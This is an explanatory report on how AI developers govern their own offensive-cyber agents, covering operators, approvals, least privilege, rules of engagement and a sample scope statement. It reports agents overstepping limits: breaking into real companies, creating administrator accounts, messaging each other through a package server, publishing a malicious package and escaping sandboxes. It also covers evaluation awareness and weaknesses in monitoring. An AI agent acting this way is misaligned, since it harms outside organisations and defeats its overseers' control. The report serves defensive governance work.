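# AI developers' own agents with offensive cyber capability: who may run them and what must be checked before they run

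## What these agents are and why developers run them

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also use those models inside their own research systems, in some cases for computer security work. A researcher gives a model a command line and a target machine, and the model looks for a flaw in the target, writes a program to exploit it and tries to break in. This resembles penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems and report how they did it. But the agent works for hours without a person choosing each step, and the developer has often switched off protections that customers cannot remove. In 2026 several such agents got into real systems whose owners had never agreed to a test. Governing these agents means deciding who may run one, what that person must check beforehand, who can stop it, and who is responsible for any damage.

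### Terms

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. It issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. *Offensive capability* is the ability to find security flaws in computer systems and use them to gain access. Security researchers call such a flaw a vulnerability and the means of using it an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had no days to fix.

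Public AI products carry safeguards against this kind of use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement on its model GPT-6 Astra shortly before release, describes several layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that check the traffic for signs of abuse), and later detection of misuse that got through. *Reduced safeguards* means that the developer has turned one or more of these off or down. The extent of the reduction varies. In August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted security teams a more permissive version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because many defenders were running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In some of its own tests, OpenAI keeps the safeguards in an observation-only mode, where they monitor activity but do not intervene, and in others it uses no safeguards.

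A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. It can fail, because it is itself software that somebody had to configure. Security researchers want to measure, among other things, whether agents can get past such barriers. In one expert-led assessment, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened web browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer.

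A *privileged research agent* is an agent run by or for its developer with abilities, access or freedom from safeguards that ordinary users do not get. The model may be more capable than any on sale, its permissions (credentials and system settings) may give it access to parts of the developer's network, and its classifiers may be off. The risk arises when ability, access and missing safeguards are combined in one run. An unreleased model in a chat window with no tools cannot break into anything, while a customer's agent has tools but works behind filters. The definition also covers agents run by outside evaluators, which are companies or public institutes that test a developer's model in their own environment, often before its public release.

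### What developers use them for

The best-documented use of these agents is measuring a model's capabilities. To decide which protections a new model needs, a developer must first find out the most the model can do, so it gives the model real or realistic break-in tasks.

Developers also run these agents to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Security tasks suit this method because success is easy to check, for example by testing whether the agent got into a machine. These training runs also involve large numbers of agents acting on computers, using an unfinished model whose behavior nobody has assessed yet. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in the summer of 2026 to improve isolation and network controls, though *Path to Astra* does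 not report how many of the tasks in those runs concerned security.

Developers and institutes can also use agents to test their own defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, tested a staging copy of its research platform this way over two weeks. AISI staff used a range of models to look for misconfigurations, and found and fixed several real issues. Consent is simple in such cases because the tester owns the target.

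Running these agents is less simple when the aim is to repair someone else's software. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used the company's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on, all since fixed, and that Poland's CERT Polska found six in an operating system for network routers. In a wider review of 27 software projects using several companies' models, maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. These figures come from a company that supplies the models, and they cover only the suspected flaws that maintainers assessed, but the published fixes are strong evidence that the agents found real flaws.

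These uses overlap. While OpenAI was measuring how well Astra could exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the agent also found and used two zero-days. The test had produced dangerous knowledge about someone else's product, so OpenAI had to start disclosing the two flaws to the maintainers.

### Why the classifiers come off

Suppose an agent solves 5 of 100 break-in tasks with every public safeguard switched on. The model could be weak, or it could be strong but blocked by a good filter, and these two cases call for quite different precautions. Developers can find out which it is only by running the agent without the filter.

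The difference matters in practice because the filter can fail while the ability remains. OpenAI tests its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around the rules. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. A thief who copied the model would not run the company's classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, lists encryption of saved copies among its internal protections.

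Safeguards can also hide what a model is inclined to do without them. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test with decoys. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result calls for some caution, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report for Astra's successor, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated.

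AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's practice in July 2026 as testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. The argument above supports turning off filters, because a classifier distorts the measurement, but it does not support allowing internet access. AISI later ran its hardest test to date, described below, with the internet off.

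### Four things that are easily confused

An agent's *skill* determines which systems it could break into if it were connected to them. Its *permissions* are what its credentials and system settings technically let it do. A *reachable target* is any system the agent could contact, directly or through another service, whether or not anyone intended it to. *Authorisation* is a system owner's consent to have the system tested or accessed. Training determines the agent's skill, and engineers set its permissions and connections. Only the system's owner can give authorisation, so a developer's internal approval of a run does not replace it.

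To see why the distinction matters, suppose a developer tests an agent in a sandbox. Server A is a practice target that the developer owns. Server B belongs to a software supplier, and the agent downloads ordinary packages from it through an account that allows only downloads. Server C holds the supplier's customer records. The sandbox is not connected to C, but B is.

| | Server A | Server B | Server C |
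|---|---|---|---|
| Could the agent break in, given a connection? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What do its permissions allow? | Full testing | Downloads only | Nothing |
| Can the agent reach it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through B |
| Has the owner authorised a test? | Yes | No | No |

The exposure of a run is every system that the agent can reach and could break into, except those whose owners have consented. Here, those systems are B and C. A reviewer who looked only at permissions would pass the run, because the agent has no login for C and is permitted only to fetch files from B. But offensive capability is the ability to get more access than one's permissions grant, so a permission that holds back a weak agent may only delay a strong one. The agent may never touch B or C, but nothing in the set-up prevents it.

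The developer can shrink that remainder by copying the packages into the sandbox beforehand and cutting the connection to B, which also removes C. The remainder can also grow without any change to the network. If the developer switches to a more capable model, the remainder grows to include a server that was always reachable but too well defended for the old model, and a check from the previous month is no longer valid.

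### How strong the agents are now

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, one step above its earlier models. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Besides the browser escape, OpenAI's evidence included a chain of flaws in a hardened operating system that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

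*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, is a little more reserved. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold also refers to hardened targets, so the two findings appear to conflict, most likely because the organisations define "hardened" differently. Even the milder finding is worrying, because few of the systems that a stray research agent might encounter are fully hardened.

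The next generation followed within eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol reach the Critical level. In OpenAI's internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5% and costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. The 15 hardest challenges, which used fully protected targets, remained unsolved.

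The most detailed outside evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which presents results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, or closed practice network for attack exercises. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete an easier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger controls and no planted way in. It imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* adds that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its architecture. Each agent started with a network connection, no login for any domain, and no guidance beyond its objective, which was to gain administrative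 control of the research domain.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one run short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* puts one unusually quick run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50; this is the run that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes as taking "just over five hours". AISI had needed five months to design, build and secure the range. Twelve successes in twelve runs are impressive but don't guarantee future success, since a model with a true success rate of about 78% would still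 succeed in all 12 runs one time in twenty.

AISI listed many limits to its results. The models' cyber safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, the security updates predated September 2026, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Irregular's figures partly support the second warning. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion tasks, practically level with GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though it did better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. But AISI calls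 its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

The most important limit is that a mistake in the range's router let the agents contact protected internal services from the start, without first breaking through the outer machines. This weakens the result as evidence about outside attackers, who have to get in first, but much less as evidence about privileged research agents, which already start inside an organisation's network. The mistake is also a real case of agents having more access than intended, in a network that specialists had spent months securing. Its effects stayed inside the simulation because the internet was off.

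All this became urgent between July and September 2026 because models were becoming more capable of cyber attacks while developers and AISI were discovering that agents in their own tests had acted against outsiders. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records a February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by September it had confirmed that Astra was at that level. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party.

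## Who may run them

An operator is whoever or whatever starts an agent's run and controls its settings. A list of approved people would cover only some operators. The developer's researchers start runs, but so do automated pipelines with nobody present. Outside evaluators run unreleased models in their own environments, and selected customers get versions that refuse less than the public product. Conditions differ a good deal between these operators, and developers have disclosed much more about some than others.

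### The developer's researchers

Only "a small number" of OpenAI staff used the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the company's technical report on the incident. OpenAI describes the model as an internal research prototype, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Staff used it for internal research, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. In this description, OpenAI does not say how many people used the model or how they qualified.

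Staff can have access to such a model's inference, the process of computing its output, or to its weights, the files of numbers that training produces. A researcher with inference access sends the model tasks through the company's servers, and the company can log or refuse each request. Someone with the weights could run the model on other hardware without those controls. Weight access is therefore a much more serious risk, and fewer people need it.

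After the breach, OpenAI shut down the work that involved this family of models and locked down the weights by 23 July 2026. Two days later it stopped all training and inference with the model and with models derived from it. It also moved the checkpoints (copies saved during training) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use. This later shutdown suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete inventory when it began, and a company cannot be sure who has access to its models if it does not know where all the copies are.

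Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access stays on between tasks, so anyone who takes over such an account, human or automated, gets whatever it can open. Anthropic explains that its use of autonomous agents had grown to a scale that traditional access controls were not built for. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts before or after the cut.

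At the end of August, Anthropic was also still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than those in its newly hardened evaluation and training environments. Until the controls were finished, an employee could presumably still make that mistake. The controls also address only accidents. A researcher who wants to turn the protections off for a legitimate test needs permission, but Anthropic does not say in its post who can grant it or on what grounds.

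### Automated pipelines

In a cyber evaluation, a researcher sets up a job and software automatically launches the attempts, which can number many thousands, according to Anthropic. What each agent can do depends on the credentials the job gives it. The researcher may not be watching when the agent first uses those credentials, and may not know what else they give access to.

By design, many research jobs at OpenAI used the same credential for Artifactory, the server that supplied agents with software packages. A login record therefore shows that a research job connected, but not which one or who was responsible for it. Models also created administrator accounts for themselves. Responders removed 22 such accounts on 20 July.

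Giving each job its own credential would make tracing easier but would not contain a capable agent. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. On 8 July, a day after the cyber evaluations resumed, agents were using another flaw in the same server to access the public internet.

In November OpenAI announced a more thorough approach. Its *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that draws output from a model, including jobs that generate attempts for training and evaluation. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, a job's code requests a unique ID when a researcher starts the job. Each time the job needs output, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Every research job that involves agents must also be linked to an approved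 safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the activity is safe enough in its setting.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many teams and changes often, whereas requests to a model pass through a few uniform routes. This is a sound choice, because even a pipeline full of careless scripts gets no output without a valid ID. The check works only if there is no other way to run the model, which is one more reason to keep the weights away from most staff. The number of runs one safety case may cover also matters, since a case written for fifty attempts may not hold for fifty thousand.

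### Outside evaluators

The developer gives outside evaluators their access and the reduced safeguards that go with it. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The tests took place in a third party's environment where internet access was open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of it.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices covering isolation, checks before a run, scope and monitoring. The evaluations have since resumed with these practices in place, so the commitment seems to be a condition of access, although Anthropic words it as a request. Anthropic's post does not describe how the company would detect a broken commitment or what the consequences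 would be.

When a contractor runs a developer's model, it is unclear which of them is the operator. In the July incidents, the contractor's environment had the open connection, but Anthropic had supplied the model and agreed to run it without cyber safeguards. If the contractor reached the model through Anthropic's API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, then each step the agent took needed a reply from Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could have watched the run there and cut it off.

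Anthropic's own account supports both readings. The company states that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened in someone else's environment. In the same post, it attributes them partly to a failure of operational security and concedes that its hardening work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

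The most workable answer is to treat both the contractor and the developer as operators and divide the duties by what each can control. The contractor configures the network, so it should be responsible for what the agent can reach. The developer decides which safeguards come off and can see the traffic to its model, so it should be responsible for those. Each side may still assume the other has checked something. According to Claude's instructions, it had no internet access, but the connection was open, so somebody was relying on a network setting that nobody had confirmed. One named person should therefore have to confirm the whole arrangement before the first run, and the contract should specify which side supplies that person.

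An evaluator might object that this gives the developer too much say over outside tests, which are worth having because the developer does not run them. The objection is fair if the developer must approve every run, because a company could delay the runs it expects to go badly. The objection is weaker against a power to stop a run that has left its scope, particularly if the developer must record its reasons and the evaluator is free to publish them.

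### Customers with reduced safeguards

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it set out to extend the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. This approach depends heavily on how reliable the verification is.

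In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue for most defenders and reserves the specialised cyber models for Red. On its current help page for the programme, OpenAI lists these levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing; safeguards stay on |
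| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the Astra models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply, though a few have it as an exception | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the Astra models |
| Daybreak Red with separate model approval | Red organisations that OpenAI has also approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

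Blue is much closer to ordinary use than to Red. In tests that Axios reports, GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. Standard GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, and the version for Blue customers responded to 2%. The decision to admit an organisation to Red is therefore the one that matters for offensive work.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and goes through a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies that a company is what it claims to be. OpenAI then assesses the organisation's eligibility and suitability. The controls stay off after approval. Only an owner of the customer's workspace can turn them on for particular users, and only an owner of its API account can turn them on for a particular project. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, which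 routes every login through the company's central identity system. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an agreed list. A service can hold an API key instead of a person, so customers can also have unattended pipelines.

The extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber reflect its strength. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI rates it Critical, a level above its predecessor. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new,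 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. A customer with this model can do nearly as much as a privileged research agent, and OpenAI does not control the network the model runs in.

The programme's terms limit customers to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI forbids them to pass the access on to clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate scheme that relaxes the second rule by letting approved partners use the cyber models in security products, managed services and work for clients. A run can then involve the developer that supplies the model, the partner that operates it and the client whose systems it tests. Even after OpenAI has vetted the partner, the partner still needs the client's authorisation, which does not cover the systems of the client's suppliers.

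Anthropic has disclosed less about its partners. Those with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, whereas Claude Fable 5 customers get the version with safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing practices for Mythos 5 partners to accompany those for evaluators, although the partners already had access to the model.

These documents describe the conditions for customers in much more detail than those for staff. Even an individual who wants only Blue access has to verify their identity and register a physical security key. For OpenAI's research model, which was capable enough to break into another company, the only published condition is the phrase "a small number". The internal rules may well be stricter, and a company has reasons not to publish everything about its security, but outsiders cannot assess rules they have not seen. The research model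 also did far more damage in July than any of these documents attributes to a customer.

### Separating the roles

There is a good case for having different people request a run, approve it and respond to its alarms. A researcher on a deadline has a motive to believe that the sandbox is good enough and to dismiss an alert as noise. An approver who also handles the alerts has a motive to let the run continue, because stopping it would mean admitting that the approval was a mistake. Accountants separate the person who requests a payment from the person who approves it for much the same reason.

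OpenAI's experience shows that separation alone is not enough. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network for open connections. The responders correctly traced the activity to a cyber evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue. The agents kept using administrator access to the server until 4 July, when their traffic made the server unavailable.

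According to OpenAI's account, response staff made the decision, not the people who wanted the results, so missing information explains it better than a conflict of interest does. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not know that the message board existed. A responder in a separate role needs access to what other teams have reported and a written rule about which findings end a run. Without these, separating the roles can make matters worse, because the person who receives the alert knows less about the experiment than the researcher does.

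Reviewers can also have too much to review. Anthropic found that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide on each environment that the automated monitors flagged, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. In April Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after their owners had fixed them. Most of the flaws concerned training quality, not security, but an overloaded approver of cyber runs would face the same pressure to approve them without proper checks.

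Small teams may be unable to spare three people. A group of four that evaluates models cannot keep a separate responder awake every night, but it can rotate the roles so that nobody approves their own run and the approver of one run requests the next. Software can take the first step in a response. Anthropic's new classifier, for example, blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and then alerts a human. The developer could provide the second person for an outside evaluator, since the developer can cut off access to the model. Similarly, OpenAI's customers must already name a runner and a reviewer before their first workflow. A team that still cannot find a second person could limit itself to runs with no outside connection, where a bad decision does less harm.

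A harder objection to answer is that a short list of names does not limit thousands of automated runs. OpenAI's small group of researchers is the obvious example, and the problem arises even with a well-behaved model. Business Today reports that in a test with decoy targets and no safety instructions in the prompt, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If these are rates per run, runs are independent, and real work resembles the test, the older model has about an even chance of at least one violation in 12 runs. The newer one reaches the same odds at about 1,000 runs. That is a large improvement, but an evaluation with many thousands of runs would probably still include a violation.

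The objection is right about the limits of a list of names, but the list still restricts who can turn the safeguards off and makes somebody answerable for doing so. The approval should state the model, the safeguards that are off, the environment and the maximum number of runs, as well as the person. A system like Control Room could then refuse any job that exceeds those terms. A tenfold increase in runs or a stronger model in the same pipeline would need a new approval, even if the same researcher asked for it.

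## What the agent may do

An agent's *scope* is the stated set of targets, actions and network limits within which it may work. An approval that names only the model, the environment and the number of runs does not define the scope. The scope is a written limit that an agent can break, whereas the agent's permissions are technical settings.

An agent's permissions can be broader or narrower than the scope of its test. Suppose the scope is one practice web server, but the agent's account also opens a file store that other teams use. Only the agent's restraint protects that file store. Now suppose the scope includes a database, but an engineer forgot to open the connection to it. The agent cannot complete its task by the intended route, and a capable agent may look for another. The scope itself can also be wrong, because a developer can list a system whose owner never consented to a test.

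### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, apply this rule to AI systems by separating permissions from *affordances*, the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. For example, a network connection is an affordance, and a setting that allows downloads but no uploads is a permission. They recommend first asking whether the task needs the affordance at all, then considering every action it would make possible, and then cutting the permissions to the minimum. The order matters for an agent with offensive capability because the agent may get past restrictions on a connection, so it is safer to remove a connection the task doesn't need than to restrict it.

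Least privilege is harder to apply in offensive tests, because the agent's task is to gain access that it lacks at the start. An agent that starts as an ordinary user and becomes administrator of the practice server has done what the researcher asked. The agent may therefore take whatever access it can get on the target, but it should have almost no privileges on anything outside the target: the machine it works from, the package server, the scoring program and the network beyond.

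Withholding live internet access makes a test somewhat less realistic. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models tested, AISI once gave agents live access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. A folder of tools prepared in advance would remove most of the need for downloads, but it would do little to make the conditions more realistic. An evaluator who wants that realism should have to explain how it would improve the measurement.

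It is harder to settle in advance how long access should last. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats the delegation of a task to an agent as a contract with conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to run on secure hardware. The system checks these conditions at each action instead of only once, when it issues a credential. An agent that passes part of the task to another agent must give it narrower authority than its own. The evidence consists of formal proofs and measurements of the delay the checks add. It does not cover an agent that attacks the checking software.

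An expiry time doesn't help if conditions change before it arrives. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that an agent may have the ability and valid access to do something, yet lack a justification for doing it now. In one example, a trading agent's order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, which creates a new version of its authority. A final check rejects the order before it reaches the market because the order was issued under the old version. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, but the idea suits cyber evaluations well. An agent has authority to attack because there is a practice target, so it should lose its network access if the target goes down.

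### Why a role prompt is not an enforced limit

Developers often state an agent's limits in a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. A typical system prompt tells the model that it is a penetration tester hired to test certain machines and no others. The model processes this instruction as text, along with the task, its own earlier output and whatever the target sends back, and all of this influences its next command. A system prompt alone provides no check of that command against the instruction before it runs. A firewall checks the destination address and drops traffic to any address that is not on its list, regardless of what the model has concluded about that address.

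In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Ibrahim and Li argue that limits in a prompt cannot reliably prevent this once an agent has powerful tools, and that developers should build least privilege into the system "rather than relying on model behavior". In the cases described below, there was no attacker, and the models' own reasoning led them to continue when a careful person would have stopped.

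Technical controls can fail too. A firewall with a mistake in its list will allow or block the wrong traffic, and OpenAI's agents turned a shared download credential into administrator access by exploiting a flaw in the server that issued it. A developer should therefore state each limit in the prompt and also enforce it with a technical control wherever possible.

### Rules of engagement for human testers

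Human penetration testers already work under written limits. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines *rules of engagement* as detailed guidelines and constraints on how a security test proceeds. The parties agree on these rules before the test, and the testers may then carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time. NIST's template covers which systems to test and which to leave alone, the schedule, contacts, data handling and the response if something goes wrong.

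Some standards separate the scope of a test from its rules of engagement. In the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the scope defines what the testers test and the rules of engagement define how. The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires an approved plan with the systems in scope, a start date and an end date. It also requires rules of engagement written before the test. An agent needs both the scope and the rules, so a single statement is simpler.

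Organisations have updated rules of engagement for new technology before. The US General Services Administration's guide *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022) lists a 2015 revision that changed its rules-of-engagement template and added cloud computing. Most of the usual contents apply to agents unchanged: targets and exclusions, start and end times, permitted techniques, rules for data the tester comes across, and a contact.

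The document omits what a professional already knows, and that knowledge does not carry over to an agent. Shajari points out that professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of dismissal or prosecution restrain a trusted employee who technically could do harm, and that many of these restraints have no straightforward equivalent for software. A human tester who came across a real company with the client's name would ring the client. An agent running at three in the morning, as one of several thousand, can check with someone only if the developer has built a channel and someone answers it. The agent's rules therefore have to spell out more than a person's would, above all what to do when the situation does not match the rules.

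### A sample scope statement

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent can steal a planted file from Larkfield Freight, a fictional shipping company simulated on three virtual machines in a sandbox. The scope statement might read as follows.

| | What the agent receives | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Attack only the machines at 10.20.0.11, 10.20.0.12 and 10.20.0.13, which use the name larkfield.test. | Prompt and technical control: a firewall allows traffic to these addresses only |
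| Exclusions | Do not attack any other system, even if you can reach it, it has a similar name, or you think it is simulated. | Prompt and technical control: the same firewall |
| Permitted actions | On the targets you may scan, exploit flaws, guess passwords and read files. Do not delete data or shut a machine down. | Prompt only |
| Your own machine | Do not try to break out of the machine you are working from. | Prompt and technical control: isolation, and a monitor that ends the run |
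| Network limits | Do not access the internet. Your tools are already installed. | Prompt and technical control: no outside connection |
| Supplied credential | You have one login, for a clerk's account on 10.20.0.11. It expires eight hours after the start. | Technical control: the login server disables the account |
| Credentials you find | Use them only on the three targets. | Prompt and technical control: the firewall blocks their use elsewhere |
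| Impossible task | If a target stops responding or the task seems impossible, run the end-task command and give your reason. A justified stop carries no penalty. | Prompt and technical control: software checks the targets every minute and ends the run if one is down |

The name ending in .test is an easy precaution. Internet standards reserve that ending for testing, so no real organisation can have a public website under it.

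The limit on permitted actions is the only one that relies entirely on the prompt. Better engineering would do little to change this, because the agent's job is to become administrator of the machines it attacks, and an administrator can delete data. The developer can still limit the consequences by keeping nothing of value on the machines and restoring them from a saved copy after each run.

Several of the other instructions seem redundant while the firewall works, but they become important when somebody has misconfigured the network, as in the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026.

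### Three incidents without a stated scope

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 that the company reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and, wrongly, that they had no internet access. These statements accidentally gave the agents some permissions, but Anthropic set no scope, meaning limits on where they could look for the flag.

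Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. The model wrote in its reasoning that the business's site was real, but attacked it anyway on the grounds that it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. The model made the same mistake in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account. The sample statement's line on exclusions forbids an agent from inferring its scope from what it can reach, as the model did here.

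During its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document saying that staff of the fictional company installed a certain software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It took hundreds of actions to get an account, and at one point tried to find money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter that company's database.

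A list of targets alone might not have prevented this, because the model meant to attack the fictional company throughout and the package harmed outsiders anyway. In later simulated tests, Anthropic saw a model get around an explicit ban by reasoning that publishing a package "isn't really 'attacking' the registry", but a ban on using the internet is much harder to reinterpret.

An unreleased research model lost its target partway through a run because the environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The runs in these incidents took up to about 34 hours of active work, so an agent could still be running after the target it had permission to attack was gone. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company as real. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign about its newer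 models. It has since replayed the run many times from that moment, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

Permission to abandon an impossible task would have helped far more. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone in every replay except those that began later, when it was debating whether the internet around it was real. In those, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The software must also let the model stop. In a fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times during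 the run, in which it also broke into an outside organisation's machine.

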